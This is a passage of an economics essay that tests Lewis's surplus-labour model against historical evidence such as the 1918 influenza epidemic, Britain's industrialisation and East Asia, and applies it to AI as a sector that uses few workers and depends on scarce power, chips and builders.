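In the most famous test, the economist Theodore Schultz studied the 1918 influenza epidemic in India, which killed 6% of the population and cut the workforce by about 8% (Olken, 2021, *Labor Markets*, MIT lecture slides). If a quarter of rural workers were surplus, the share Olken attributes to Lewis, farming should have carried on as before.

Schultz had no direct figures for output, so he compared the area sown in 1919–20 with that in 1916–17, when the weather was similar. Provinces with more deaths reduced their sown area more. The elasticity was about 0.4, so a province that lost 10% of its people would sow about 4% less land. The result was statistically significant, although the sample had only ten provinces.

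The main objection to Schultz's result is that the survivors would have had to reallocate the land to keep it all sown. Influenza killed people whether or not their labour was surplus. It might kill the only man who could plough one family's plot while three underemployed brothers next door survived, and the plot would then lie unsown until someone else took it over. People who leave for factory jobs, however, can come from households that can spare them. Schultz's result is therefore good evidence that losing 8% of its workers at random would harm India, but weaker evidence about what happens when people choose to leave.

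Later work on the epidemic suggests that labour did become scarcer. Fenske, Gupta and Yuan found in *Demographic Shocks and Women's Labor Market Participation* that more women were working in 1921 in the districts with the most influenza deaths, mainly in services, and that this increase had disappeared by 1931. They suggest that rising wages and the desperation of widows partly caused the increase. Rising wages don't fit a large labour surplus, though the women's response supports Lewis's point that some of the labour supply was outside paid work.

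A more recent estimate that Gollin cites puts surplus labour at about 20% of India's farm workers. But it assumes that farms, many of them inefficiently small, would grow to an efficient size. Without changes in landholding, those workers are not really available.

Lewis came to consider this argument irrelevant to his model. In 1968, he still believed that India or Egypt could move about a tenth of its unskilled traditional workers without much loss. But he said the model only required that modern firms could hire plenty of people at a steady wage, regardless of how much those people had produced in traditional work.

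### Wages, profits and China's turning point

By that standard, wages and profits are the better test. The economic historian Robert Allen found that in Britain, from about 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose much faster than real wages, and profits took a growing share of income. Wages caught up later. Lewis predicted this sequence, but it doesn't prove that Britain had surplus labour, because machines that raised the demand for capital could have had the same effect.

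The evidence from East Asia is less favourable to Lewis's model. In the worked example, the profit share almost triples before the turning point. But in the figures that Gollin cites, the division of income between labour and capital stayed roughly constant in China from 1978 to 1997, and in four other East Asian economies from 1960 to 1990. These economies industrialised among the fastest on record, so they should have fitted the model best.

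Economists have nevertheless argued at length about whether China has reached its turning point. The title of a 2010 paper states that it had, while the title of a 2013 IMF paper still poses this as a question. If surplus workers had kept Chinese manufacturing cheap, running out of them should raise wages, lower returns on investment and weaken China's position in exports.

Rising wages alone don't show that the supply of workers has tightened, since wages also rise when workers become more productive. Rural China also had no single wage to measure from. Household spending there in 2009 was about as unequal as income was across all of Qatar or Nicaragua. Some people would have moved for a small raise and others only for a large one. The supply of workers therefore probably tightened gradually, so a range of years makes more sense as an estimate than a single date.

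Gollin concludes that nearly all the details of Lewis's model conflict with the evidence, but that its central idea of a dual economy is right. A country near the top of the world income distribution produces about 45 times as much per worker in farming as one near the bottom, and about four times as much outside farming.

A large productivity gap does not prove that a country has surplus workers. Vollrath (2008), in *The Dual Economy in Long-run Development*, cites estimates that in the United States in 1840, output per worker in farming was only 40% of that in the rest of the economy, but output per hour was 77%. Much of the gain in output when people left farming would therefore have come from longer hours. In Vollrath's model, the productivity gap exists even though people move freely between the two sectors, because rural families choose to have more children and work less.

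### A new sector that needs few workers

Now suppose a machine can do the modern worker's job. It costs 500, on top of the 500 of capital the job needed before, and for simplicity it runs for free and never wears out. The owner's 1,000 of capital produces 230 a year, all of it profit. If the owner reinvests half, the sector grows 11.5% a year, slightly faster than when it employed people.

Lewis's mechanism of growth therefore still works without the workers. As for who would buy all the output, Malthus asked Ricardo much the same question about capitalists who keep reinvesting, and Ricardo replied that they would buy more capital. Borrowing can also speed up growth. In Lewis's account, bank credit pays for extra investment until profits have grown enough to replace it.

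The machine-operated sector has no turning point. In the first version of the example, growth falls to 5% when the wage reaches 180, whereas the machine-operated sector keeps growing at 11.5%. It in effect stays in Lewis's first phase, because it can always add "workers" at the cost of making them.

A labour shortage would also encourage the switch. When the wage is 130, a firm that earns a 20% return on capital benefits from replacing a worker with a machine that costs less than 650. When the wage is 180 and the return has fallen to 10%, that limit rises to 1,800. The turning point, which ought to raise wages, can therefore lead firms to adopt the technology that keeps wages from rising.

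This matters because rising wages are how growth reaches most people in Lewis's model. An increase from 130 to 180 for the 500 modern workers is worth 25,000 a year, about 12% of the economy's output at the turning point. If machines fill the jobs, that income stays with their owners unless taxes or wider ownership redistribute it. (What happens to wages after full automation depends on more than this example contains.)

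Lower prices can also spread the gains, but only to people with money to spend. In Lewis's example of sugar, output per acre had roughly tripled in 75 years, yet sugar workers still walked barefoot, because farming for food in the tropics paid so little that plantations could always find cheap labour. Most of the benefit went to buyers in industrial countries.

The cost of the machines and of running them now limits growth. If each machine needs 80 a year in electricity and repairs, profits fall to 150 and growth to 7.5%. If the total capital cost doubles instead, growth halves. Lewis considered capital and natural resources the real bottlenecks, even with unlimited labour. Ricardo feared that landlords would take a growing share of profits as land ran short. The owners of scarce power supplies or chip factories could do the same in a sector operated by machines.

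However, a sector that needs almost no labour is very different from one that needs none. Suppose each unit of modern capacity needed a tenth of a worker instead of a whole one. The same 400 surplus workers could operate ten times as much new capacity, but at 10% growth this would delay the turning point only from 17 years to 39. If capacity doubled every year, the turning point would move from 2.3 years to 5.4, a delay of about three years.

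### When workers move the other way

In Lewis's model, people move from odd jobs and small farms into modern firms, but AI could send some of them back. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a typical Latin American economy in which half of all work is informal, meaning outside the tax and social protection systems. Its formal firms use workers, equipment and imported AI, while its informal businesses use only labour.

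The model then simulates a 1% fall in the price of AI, which gradually returns to normal, and tracks the economy for five years. Whether formal jobs shrink depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers. In the main version, they shrink if this elasticity is above about 1.35. The threshold is higher than 1, the value one might expect, because cheaper AI also helps formal firms produce and invest more. If households readily switch between formal and informal products, the threshold rises to about 1.88. If the products are strong complements, formal employment can fall at lower elasticities, because extra demand for informal services pushes up wages everywhere.

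When the elasticity is 1.5, formal employment falls and informal employment rises. The informal rise is five or six times as large as the formal fall, so workers moving from formal to informal jobs, the reverse of Lewis's flow, can account for at most about a fifth of it. The rest comes from people working more hours because wages rise. When the elasticity is 0.8, employment rises in both sectors, and wages rise more than they do at 1.5.

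The effects are also tiny. With the elasticity at 1.5, formal jobs fall by an average of less than a thousandth of one percent per quarter, if the published figures are proportional changes. This is partly because the price change in the model is so small. Korinek and McKelvey's American figures imply that the quality-adjusted price of AI has been falling by roughly 90% a year. The model is a linear approximation around its starting point, so its results can't safely be multiplied by 90 to estimate the effect of a fall that large.

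It probably also understates the harm to displaced workers, because it assumes that formal and informal jobs pay the same. If modern jobs paid 30% more than traditional ones, which is Lewis's figure, a worker who went back to a traditional job would lose 23% of their pay.

Montes-Rojas and colleagues found no direct estimates for Latin America of the most important number, how easily AI replaces workers. From indirect evidence, they took 0.8 to 1.6 as a plausible range, which includes both outcomes. They also cite an International Labour Organization and World Bank estimate that generative AI could affect 26% to 38% of jobs in the region, and that only 2% to 5% of jobs face a serious risk of automation. The reverse flow is a real possibility, but there is little reason so far to forecast it.

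### How much AI firms still depend on people

The argument against a sector without workers is that today's AI firms still depend on them. The firms have few employees for their revenue, but other people design and make their chips, build and wire their data centres, and keep the power stations running. Their customers need workers too. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite a field study in which an AI assistant was valuable because it helped people do their jobs. It raised its users' productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains for the less experienced.

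A firm's own payroll is a poor measure of its dependence on human work because it leaves out the wages paid by its suppliers. An AI company with sales of $50 billion might pay its staff $3 billion, or 6% of sales, and spend $35 billion on computing, power and other inputs. If 40% of the money paid to suppliers ends up as wages along the supply chain, total wages come to $17 billion, or 34% of sales. Moving staff to a contractor would reduce the company's payroll but leave total wages about the same.

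Even the broader wage share can mislead. It falls when chip makers raise their profit margins, even without any automation. It can also fall while the sector needs more workers than ever. If sales double to $100 billion and wages along the whole chain rise from $17 billion to $30 billion, the share drops from 34% to 30% even though the wage bill grows by 76%.

Hours of work are more informative, especially the extra hours needed for each addition to capacity. If the sector doubles its computing capacity and total hours along the supply chain rise 60%, it still depends heavily on finding workers. If hours rise 5%, it depends much less on finding workers, and if they fall over several doublings of capacity, a labour-free sector is becoming plausible. The count should include construction and chip-making, because a shortage of workers there could stop the expansion even if the AI company had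 no staff.

Local labour shortages offer a test similar to Schultz's. If data centres take longer to build where electricians are scarce, human work is still a limit. If the delays disappear as robots take over the wiring, and not because builders bring in electricians from elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the sector's dependence on human work is falling.

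## Checking what the new sector must buy from the old economy

A new sector has to buy more than labour. Early factories needed food for their workers and cotton for their looms, and data centres need electricity and chips. If the supply of one of these inputs grows slowly and nothing can replace it, the new sector eventually slows down too.

### Ricardo on food and profits

Ricardo's *An Essay on Profits* (1815) explains how costly food can slow an entire economy. Ricardo measures everything in wheat, counted in quarters, an old unit for grain. The first farmers take the best land, where capital worth 200 quarters earns a profit of 100, or 50%. As the population grows, later farmers have to use land that is poorer or further away, where capital worth 210 quarters earns a profit of 90, or 43%.

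Farmers compete for the best land until its rent equals the extra profit it earns over the worst land in use. Capital also moves between farming and other businesses until both earn the same return, so the worst land in use sets the rate of profit everywhere. In industry, profits fall because wages have to rise when food becomes more expensive.

| Capital on all farms (quarters) | Profit rate | Total profits | Total rent |
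|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 630 | 36% | 228 | 42 |
| 1,100 | 25% | 275 | 125 |
| 1,880 | 11% | 205.5 | 314.5 |

Total profits peak and then decline, even though capital keeps growing. If owners reinvest half their profits, capital growth falls from 25% a year in the first row to 5.5% in the last.

Farming methods never improve in this table, but Ricardo knew they could. He listed three things that could raise profits again: lower wages, better farming and cheaper imported food. He wrote the essay to argue against restrictions on grain imports. Better farming later did far more than the table allows for, as the American record since 1950 shows.

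### How much progress farming needs

Jorgenson (1967), in *Surplus Agricultural Labour and the Development of Industry*, gives a condition for industry to get started. He assumes that land is fixed, farms use no manufactured equipment, and people want only a certain amount of food. Let *a* be the yearly growth of farm productivity, *n* the fastest rate at which the population can grow, and *b* the percentage by which harvests would rise with 1% more land.

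While everyone farms, food per person grows at *a* − *b* × *n*, because a larger population has less land per person. Farming can therefore yield a lasting surplus only if

*a* > *b* × *n*.

If *b* is 0.3 and the population grows by 2% a year, farm productivity has to grow by more than 0.6% a year. If better medicine raised population growth to 3%, productivity would have to grow by more than 0.9%.

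Once there is a surplus, the farm share of the population falls by (*a* − *b* × *n*)/(1 − *b*) a year. If farm productivity grows 1% a year in the first example, the share takes about 121 years to halve, and the number of farmers keeps rising in the meantime. If it grows 2% a year, the share halves in 35 years.

Jorgenson finds that industry can begin with any positive amount of capital if the food surplus keeps growing. The model also produces a burst of industrial growth at the start, but only because the industrial workforce starts from zero.

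The condition is too strict for an economy that can import food or whose factories can supply its farms with machinery and fertiliser. Failing it is a much weaker warning sign for an economy that trades than for an isolated farm economy.

### The food problem

*The Food Problem and the Evolution of International Income Levels* (Gollin, Parente and Rogerson, 2004) models an economy in which industry helps farming by supplying equipment. People need a fixed amount of food and want no more. Modern farming methods improve by 0.74% a year, and the first workers can leave the land once these methods become more productive than the traditional ones. Farms start to use manufactured equipment later.

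In the version of the model fitted to Britain, workers begin to leave farming in 1708 and equipment arrives in 1800. Gollin and colleagues chose the settings to match the farm share of employment in 1800 and 1950, so the match in those two years doesn't test the model. The model follows British income per person fairly closely from 1820 to 1990, except during the period of the world wars.

Countries with less efficient farms start later:

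| Farm efficiency compared with Britain | Start of industrialisation | Income at the start compared with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1800 | 42% |
| 35% | 1850 | 21% |
| 24% | 1900 | 11% |
| 17% | 1950 | 5.5% |
| 12% | 2000 | 2.7% |

Each halving of farm efficiency delays the start by about 94 years, which is how long productivity takes to double at 0.74% a year. Industrial efficiency doesn't affect this date, but it largely determines what happens next. If a country starts in 1950 with industry half as efficient as Britain's, half its workers have left farming by 1989, and it catches up somewhat. If its industry is an eighth as efficient, that doesn't happen until 2014, and the country falls further behind.

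In this model, a sudden improvement in farming, such as the Green Revolution's new crop varieties, can double a country's income in about twelve years. But it doesn't change the country's long-run income relative to the leader's, because farming eventually becomes a tiny part of the economy.

The efficiency gaps in the table are the values the model needs to produce each date, and Gollin and colleagues had no direct measurements to compare them with. A start in 2000 requires an eightfold gap with Britain, while the research they cite on whole economies found gaps of up to fivefold. Across 62 developing countries between 1960 and 1990, they found that farm employment fell more where farm output per person rose more, but their regression explains only 18% of the variation.

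The biggest weakness is the assumption that each country grows its own food. Gollin and colleagues defend it by noting that net imports supplied only about 5% of calories in low-income countries in 2000. But Tombe (2010), in *The Missing Food Problem*, argues that low food imports themselves contribute to the income gaps between countries. Countries with especially unproductive farms have the most to gain from buying food abroad and moving their workers into other work.

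### Coal and overseas land

Before industrialisation, land supplied fuel, clothing and building materials as well as food. Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, argues that productivity was bound to stay low while heat came from wood and mechanical energy mainly from muscle. He thinks the harder question is why the Industrial Revolution did not soon stop, and his answer is coal. A forest provides only as much wood each year as it grows, whereas a coal seam holds fuel built up over millions of years. He estimates that replacing the energy from British coal in about 1815 would have taken 15 million acres of forest.

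That figure measures how much land coal replaced, not how much growth Britain would have lost without it. If fuel had been scarcer, its price would have risen, and people would have burned less, imported more timber or made fewer things that needed heat. Historians still disagree about how important coal was.

*Capital Substitution in an Industrial Revolution* (Staley and Berg, 2012) turns Wrigley's argument into a model in which machines and buildings require materials from both land and industry. As long as the elasticity of substitution between these materials is below one, the slow land-based sector holds back the whole economy. Once the elasticity passes one, growth jumps to a much higher rate. This fits inventions such as Cort's puddling process, which reduced the iron industry's dependence on wood. But Staley and Berg assume that the elasticity rises over time, so their model can't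 explain why it passed one when it did.

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz added overseas land to the argument in 2000. He held that the most developed parts of China were about as advanced as those of Europe in the eighteenth century, and that Britain pulled ahead because it had coal and imports from the New World. He calculated that replacing Britain's New World cotton with wool would have required almost 9 million acres of sheep pasture in 1815 and over 23 million in 1830 (quoted in Aoki 2022, *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence*). The 1830 figure is more than all of Britain's crop and pasture land. Adding sugar and timber brings it to between 25 and 30 million acres.

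These figures leave out the land that Britain's exports saved its customers. Theodoridis, Warde and Kander (2018) counted both imports and exports in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*. They found that Britain's exports saved more land abroad than its imports saved at home, except in the early nineteenth century. Even then, potash mattered more than cotton or timber. They also found that coal generally saved more land than trade provided. Pomeranz's dates fall in the early nineteenth century, so Britain may well have gained land through trade at the time, but the gain didn't last.

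In Aoki's model, extra land could start lasting growth. Manufacturing productivity improves only if some people manufacture full time. While land is scarce, everyone farms and makes household goods on the side, and any extra food supports more children. A sudden increase in land makes people rich enough to buy manufactured goods, and some leave farming to make them. A gradual increase may not work, because the population can grow just as fast.

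Aoki adds 15 million acres for coal and 25 million for imports to a base of 23 million, which multiplies the land supply by 2.74. That is enough for the model economy to escape stagnation. By about 1775 to 1800, 47% of its workers are in farming, close to the British figures of 48% in 1759 and 42% in 1801 to 1803.

Under the model's settings, land must increase about 2.4-fold for the escape to happen. By Aoki's method, coal alone increases it 1.65-fold and imports alone 2.09-fold, so in the model Britain needed both. The threshold depends on how strongly people prefer having children to buying manufactured goods, which Aoki says is hard to measure. The model shows that Pomeranz's argument is coherent, but it is weak evidence that coal alone would not have been enough.

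### Calculating when an input runs short

The same check works for any fast-growing sector. First list the inputs that the sector cannot make for itself. For each one, find the sector's present share of the supply and the largest share it could realistically get. Then

years to the limit = ln(largest share / present share) / ln[(1 + demand growth) / (1 + supply growth)].

Demand for an input usually grows more slowly than the sector's output, because producers learn to use less of it per unit. If output doubles every year and each unit needs 30% less of the input than the year before, demand grows 40% a year. The table shows how long such a sector's demand takes to reach half of the input's supply. The shares and growth rates are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not data from a real industry.

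| Present share of supply | Supply grows 3% a year | Supply grows 10% a year | Supply grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.7 years | 16.2 years | 34.5 years |
| 5% | 7.5 years | 9.5 years | 20.3 years |
| 25% | 2.3 years | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |

If supply grows 3% a year, the sector that starts by using 1% of it can grow almost 7,000-fold before reaching the limit, while the one that starts at 25% can grow only about fivefold. Once a sector reaches the limit, its output can still grow about 47% a year if its share of supply stays constant and it keeps using 30% less input per unit each year.

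The sector can run into trouble well before this date, because it also has to compete for new supply. Suppose it uses 2% of a supply that grows 3% a year. If its demand grows 40% a year, it takes about a quarter of the new supply at first. After a little over four years it needs all of it, although it uses only 7.5% of the total. After that, other users have to cut back or suppliers have to expand faster.

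Substitution, imports and higher prices can each relax the limit:

- **Substitution** lowers the sector's demand for the scarce input, as coal did for wood. The substitute then needs its own line in the calculation.
- **Imports** help when the shortage is local. They can't help when the whole world is short, so the calculation should use world supply for goods that trade easily.
- **Higher prices** let the sector outbid other users. If an input makes up 10% of its costs, a doubling of the price raises total costs by only 10%. At 60% of costs, the same doubling would hurt much more.

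Higher prices also encourage suppliers to expand, but expansion takes time. If a new plant takes five years to build and demand grows 40% a year, demand will be 5.4 times as high by the time the plant opens. Its owners have to commit to building it long before they know whether that demand will appear.

### Power, chips and builders for AI

AI output per dollar of inputs grows unusually fast. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for the United States imply that, at the 2024 and 2025 pace of efficiency gains, quality-adjusted output would have risen almost elevenfold a year even if spending had stayed flat. That probably overstates how well AI could cope with a shortage of inputs, since researchers need more computing power to find many of these improvements.

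An estimate of how soon electricity will run short has to use the power that the grid can deliver where companies want to build. AI's share of national consumption is a poor guide because a data centre needs a large amount of power at one site, and a region can have enough power stations but too few transmission lines or transformers. Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power, but they may then have to wait for turbines. They can also build in regions with spare capacity, which works better for training AI models than for services that need a fast response.

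Advanced chips are a different case, because AI companies are already the main customers for some components, such as high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks next to the processor. Outbidding everyone else lets a buyer that already takes 80% of a supply increase its purchases by only 25%. Further growth depends on new factories and better designs. Memory makers can also switch production from ordinary memory, which raises the prices of phones and computers, but a new factory takes years to build and equip.

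Demand for construction workers depends on how much capacity companies add each year, so workers can become scarce while the total number of data centres is still small, and can quickly become plentiful again. Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity and adds 40 in one year. If growth then slows from 40% to 20%, it adds only 28 the next year and needs 30% fewer builders, even though its capacity is still growing. This makes it risky to train workers for a boom, especially electricians, whose apprenticeships usually last four or five years.

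An estimate for AI should use separate figures for each of these inputs. A single total for "infrastructure" would make it hard to see which input is scarcest, and a data centre without a grid connection or memory chips is of little use even if it has everything else.

### Whether investors keep paying long enough

AI companies also have to buy all these inputs before most of the revenue arrives. Suppose AI investment starts at 1% of GDP and grows 140% a year, while GDP grows 5%. In less than four years, AI investment would reach 20% of GDP, which is about the total investment of a typical rich country. AI investment growth therefore has to slow well before then, unless the whole economy starts growing much faster.

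In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) models what happens if investors lose confidence during the build-up. AI capital does work that people used to do, which moves income towards the owners of capital. As these owners get richer, they save more, which lowers the long-run interest rate and allows the economy to sustain a larger stock of capital. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital, with a threshold in between.

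When the economy starts at the low level, investors with correct expectations never finance the move to the high level, because they value capital at what it will earn in an economy they expect to stay at the low level. A period of excessive optimism can move the economy to the high level. Investors overestimate the return on AI capital, which raises share prices and investment, and the interest rate rises as companies compete for savings.

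If capital passes the threshold before investors lose too much of their optimism, share prices fall but the economy continues to the high level. Otherwise, prices crash and the capital stock gradually shrinks back to where it started. If investors learn faster than a certain speed, no initial level of optimism that the model allows is enough to get capital past the threshold.

In Caballero's numerical example, the threshold is about 11% above the starting level of capital and the high level is 33% above it. Investors initially expect returns five percentage points higher than they will get. The transition succeeds if this error takes 20 years to halve and fails if it takes one year. Caballero chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to data, so they are not evidence of how likely the current boom is to fail.

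The most direct evidence Caballero cites is a 2025 study by Andrews and Farboodi, who found that long-term interest rates on American government debt fell around major AI model releases. The model predicts a lower long-run rate if AI succeeds, but rates could also fall for other reasons, such as investors expecting lower growth.

In the model, wages never fall below their starting level even if the boom fails, and the owners of capital bear the losses. This is probably too reassuring, because the model has no unemployment, defaults or banking crises. It also assumes that capital wears out at 5% a year, so without new investment the capital stock would halve in about 14 years. If AI chips wore out or became obsolete at 20% a year, the stock of chips would halve in only three and a half years, and a short loss of confidence could undo much more of the build-up.

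## Reading the pace of past shifts out of farming

History gives a rough check on estimates of how fast a new sector takes over. The best-documented case is the movement of workers out of farming, which happened at different times in different countries. The table gives the approximate years in which agriculture's share of employment fell to 50%, 25% and 10%.

| Country | 50% | 25% | 10% | Years from 50% to 25% | Years from 25% to 10% |
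|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1745 | 1840 | 1905 | 95 | 65 |
| United States | 1870 | 1922 | early 1950s | about 50 | about 30 |
| Japan | 1949 | 1965 | 1981 | 16 | 16 |
| South Korea | 1973 | 1985 | 2001 | 12 | 16 |
| China | 2002 | 2019 | not yet | 17 | |

These dates are interpolations between censuses, surveys and historians' estimates. The Asian dates are probably right to within a year or two. Estimates of when the United States reached the 50% mark range from the 1860s to about 1880, and the British date could be wrong by more than a century.

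Japan's 16-year figure also makes its shift look somewhat faster than it was. Its farm share had already fallen to about 50% in 1930, but the war and its aftermath sent people back to farming. Counted from 1930, the same halving took 35 years.

Farming's share of employment in China was 83.5% in 1952 and still 70.5% in 1978, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *5-2 Number of Employed Persons by Type of Industry*. It was down to 28% by 2015, according to the official counts in DBnomics' *Number of Employed Persons by Three Strata of Industry*, and has since dropped to about 23%.

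In *China Meets Global De-Industrialization*, Kohsaka (2026) says that Japan resembles the United States with a lag of 50 years, South Korea resembles Japan with a lag of 20, and China resembles South Korea with a lag of 10. Only the lag between Japan and South Korea fits the table well. Japan's farm share passed the three marks about 80, 43 and 30 years after America's, and China's passed the first two about 30 years after South Korea's. But Kohsaka's lags describe the whole pattern of industries, and the data behind them stop around 2010.

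### What the figures measure

Agriculture here includes forestry, hunting and fishing. Subsistence farmers count as employed even if they sell nothing. Statisticians classify people by their employer's industry, so a bookkeeper on a large farm counts as an agricultural worker.

Surveys of businesses leave out the self-employed and unpaid family members, who do much of the work on small farms. The International Labour Organization (ILO), whose definitions Our World in Data reproduces, warns that such surveys severely understate farming's share of employment. For countries without surveys, the ILO provides modelled values but advises against using them to compare countries.

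Farm employment is still easier to measure than output, because counting farmers does not require prices. *Structural transformation in the 20th century* (Wingender, 2014) compiled the share of workers in farming for 169 countries, partly because historical GDP is unreliable. For example, when American statisticians changed how they adjusted for prices, the estimate of average US growth between 1929 and 1950 rose from 2.6% to 3.5% a year.

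Farm employment figures from before a country's census recorded people's work are estimates. Wingender lists the first census with employment data as 1820 for the United States, 1841 for the United Kingdom and 1872 for Japan. Every British figure before 1841 is a reconstruction from sources such as tax lists and parish registers. For China, Wingender uses employment data only from 1980 and estimates earlier shares from the size of the towns. Long series also change their coverage. Our World in Data's *Employment in agriculture* uses English figures for the whole United Kingdom before 1800, which leaves out Scotland, Wales and Ireland.

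Early households are also hard to classify. A family that farmed in summer and spun wool in winter might appear in the records only as farmers. When the spinning moved to a mill, recorded industrial employment rose by more than the actual amount of industrial work.

### Why later industrialisers moved faster

Britain had to invent its machines, while later countries could buy or copy them. *Structural Transformation in Asia and the Rest of the World* attributes part of Asia's faster pace to this advantage. A country far behind the leaders can improve much faster than they do until it nearly catches up. Output per worker grew 6.8% a year in Japan from 1953 to 1970, by Kohsaka's figures, and 2.0% a year in the United States from 1950 to 1970.

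Exporting factory goods lets a country expand its factories well beyond what its own, mostly poor, population can buy, and the country can import food if its farms cannot spare the workers. Kohsaka contrasts the East Asian exporters with the many developing countries that protected heavy industries that served the home market. That strategy created few jobs for unskilled workers, and nearly all of those countries failed to industrialise.

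Countries that copy technology also have to invest in building it. Japan, South Korea and China each invested more than a third of their output at the height of their booms, far more than Britain did during the Industrial Revolution. In Lewis's terms, more reinvestment means more modern jobs each year for people to move into.

The movement of workers itself raised growth. Suppose 60 of 100 workers farm and produce 1 each, while the other 40 work in factories and produce 3 each. Output per worker is 1.8. If both kinds of work become 20% more productive and 20 farmers move to factories, output per worker rises to 2.64. Higher productivity at the original jobs accounts for 0.36 of the 0.84 gain, and the move accounts for the other 0.48. In a similar calculation for Japan, Kohsaka attributes 29% of productivity growth from 1953 to 1970 to such moves between sectors, or about two percentage points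 a year. The moves contributed about half a point from 1970 to 1990, and their effect was negative after 1990.

These three Asian countries are a poor guide to the typical late starter because they are on the list for their success. Kohsaka finds no similar rise and fall of manufacturing employment in Latin America or Africa, where many people went from farms straight into services. An estimate that treats South Korea's twelve years as normal assumes that the new sector will also succeed.

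### Pulled out by industry or released by farming

Workers can leave farming for two reasons. Suppose 100 people each need one unit of food and a farm worker produces two, so 50 people have to farm. If better seeds and ploughs double a farmer's output, only 25 are needed, and the other 25 need other work even if industry hasn't improved. Economists call this labour push. In labour pull, better technology in industry raises wages there enough to attract workers from farms. In a closed economy that needs a fixed amount of food, pull works only if machines can replace the departing farmers.

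Prices help distinguish pull from push. When industry improves faster than farming, factory goods become cheaper relative to food, which points to pull. When farming improves faster, food becomes relatively cheap, which points to push.

In *Structural Change Out of Agriculture*, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011) built a model with both pull and push channels and applied it to 12 industrialised countries since the nineteenth century. They found that pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960. Pull also mattered more in countries at an early stage of the shift. Their 2009 working paper had concluded that pull dominated on average.

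Pull mattered more than an even split between the centuries would suggest. Push became the stronger force around 1960, when fewer than a tenth of American workers were still in farming, so most of the shift had happened while pull was stronger.

Kohsaka's productivity figures fit this pattern. In the United States, farm productivity grew 3.9% a year from 1950 to 1970 and manufacturing productivity 2.4%, which favours push. In Japan, which was at an earlier stage, manufacturing productivity grew 8.5% a year from 1953 to 1970 and farm productivity 4.9%, which favours pull.

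New products may be another form of pull. Greenwood and Uysal (2004), in *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy*, argue that people who get richer spend the extra money mainly on new products rather than on more of what they already buy. Food's share of American household spending fell from 44% around 1900 to 15% a century later. Their model reproduces farming's decline without assuming that people ever stop wanting more food.

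Forecasts depend on whether pull or push dominates. If pull dominates, the new sector's wages and productivity largely determine the pace. If push dominates, the old sector can lose workers quickly even when the new one is unremarkable, so a fall in the old sector's share is weak evidence about the new technology.

The pace also varies with the business cycle. Storesletten, Zhao and Zilibotti (2019), in *Business Cycle during Structural Change*, found that in countries with large, declining farm sectors, people leave farming faster in booms than in recessions. A rate measured over a few boom years will therefore understate how long the transition takes.

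### Britain's fast industries in a slow economy

Britain is the best historical test of when a fast-growing sector starts to noticeably affect total output. According to the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, cotton output rose about 125-fold between 1770 and 1841, or 7% a year. Metal output rose 14-fold, or 3.8% a year. Over the same period, services grew 2.5-fold and farm output doubled.

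Yet total output grew just 1.0% a year from 1760 to 1801 and 1.9% from 1801 to 1831. Most of that increase came from the workforce, whose growth rose from 0.8% to 1.4% a year. Growth in output per worker rose only from about 0.2% to 0.5%.

Cotton was too small to add more to total growth. In 1841 the industry's sales were worth about 10% of national income, but raw cotton and other purchases took almost half of that, leaving value added of about 5%. The rest of the economy had been growing at roughly 1.3% a year, 5.7 points slower than cotton. Even if cotton was still growing at its average pace in 1841, it raised total growth by only about 0.3 points. To reach the one-point threshold with that gap, cotton would have had to make up about 18% of the economy.

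Falling prices also held down cotton's share of the economy. Relative to wages, cotton goods cost 7.5 times as much in 1770 as in 1841. So although the volume of cotton output rose 125-fold over that period, its value measured in wages rose about 17-fold, or 4% a year.

Earlier historians had found a more dramatic acceleration, partly because of how they weighted these industries. Harley found that an older index of industrial output used 1801 weights and so ignored the later fall in cotton prices. By 1841 cotton made up about three-quarters of that index but only about 40% of value added in the industries it covered. Harley's own index grew about a third more slowly than the earlier estimates. For 1801 to 1831, Crafts and Harley also lowered Charles Feinstein's estimate of productivity growth (output per unit of labour and capital) from 1.3% a year to 0.35%.

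Peter Temin, another economic historian, objected that if only cotton, iron and a few other industries had improved, Britain should have specialised in them and imported its other manufactures. Instead, it kept exporting a wide range of those other goods, which suggested to him that many industries were improving.

Crafts and Harley replied with a model of British trade. A growing population needed more food than British land could cheaply supply, so the country had to export more of everything to pay for imports. Foreign goods were also often poor substitutes for British ones. In their main simulation, exports of other traded manufactures rise 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841 without any technical progress in those industries, compared with an estimated actual rise of 2.1-fold. Without the limit that land places on farming, those exports rise only 1.2-fold in the model.

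This shows that Temin's evidence is compatible with narrow progress. It doesn't rule out wider progress, because some of the model's other results don't match the historical record. Food imports from temperate countries rise 15-fold in the simulation but rose about 7-fold in reality. Total output of the other traded manufactures rises 2.8-fold in the simulation, compared with an estimated fourfold in reality, and some technical progress in those industries could account for the difference.

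Later national accounts support the slow path. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) built the first annual GDP series for Great Britain from 1700 to 1870 and found it broadly consistent with Crafts and Harley's long-run output figures.

Research on occupations led to a larger revision. Crafts put the share of workers in agriculture at 56% in 1700 and 48% in 1760. Broadberry and Gardner's estimates for England, reproduced in Max Roser's *Agricultural Employment*, show the share falling from about 57% in 1381 to about 39% in 1700 and about 37% in the 1750s. If these estimates are right, agriculture's share of the workforce had fallen by about 20 percentage points before the first cotton mills.

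Crafts and Harley thought the British Industrial Revolution was exceptional more for its very low share of workers in farming than for fast growth. According to newer figures, much of the shift out of farming happened earlier, among craftsmen, traders and servants. The farm share would have fallen below 50% well before 1700, and the fall to 25% would have taken more than 140 years instead of 95. Workers leaving farming was therefore not a sign that factories were about to grow rapidly.

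### Why output and employment give different dates

According to Greenwood and Uysal, farming employed 74% of Americans in 1800 but produced only 46% of output. The rest of the economy already produced more than farming, but it didn't employ more people until six to eight decades later.

The difference arises because output per worker is usually lower in farming. If a worker outside farming produces *q* times as much as one in farming, then

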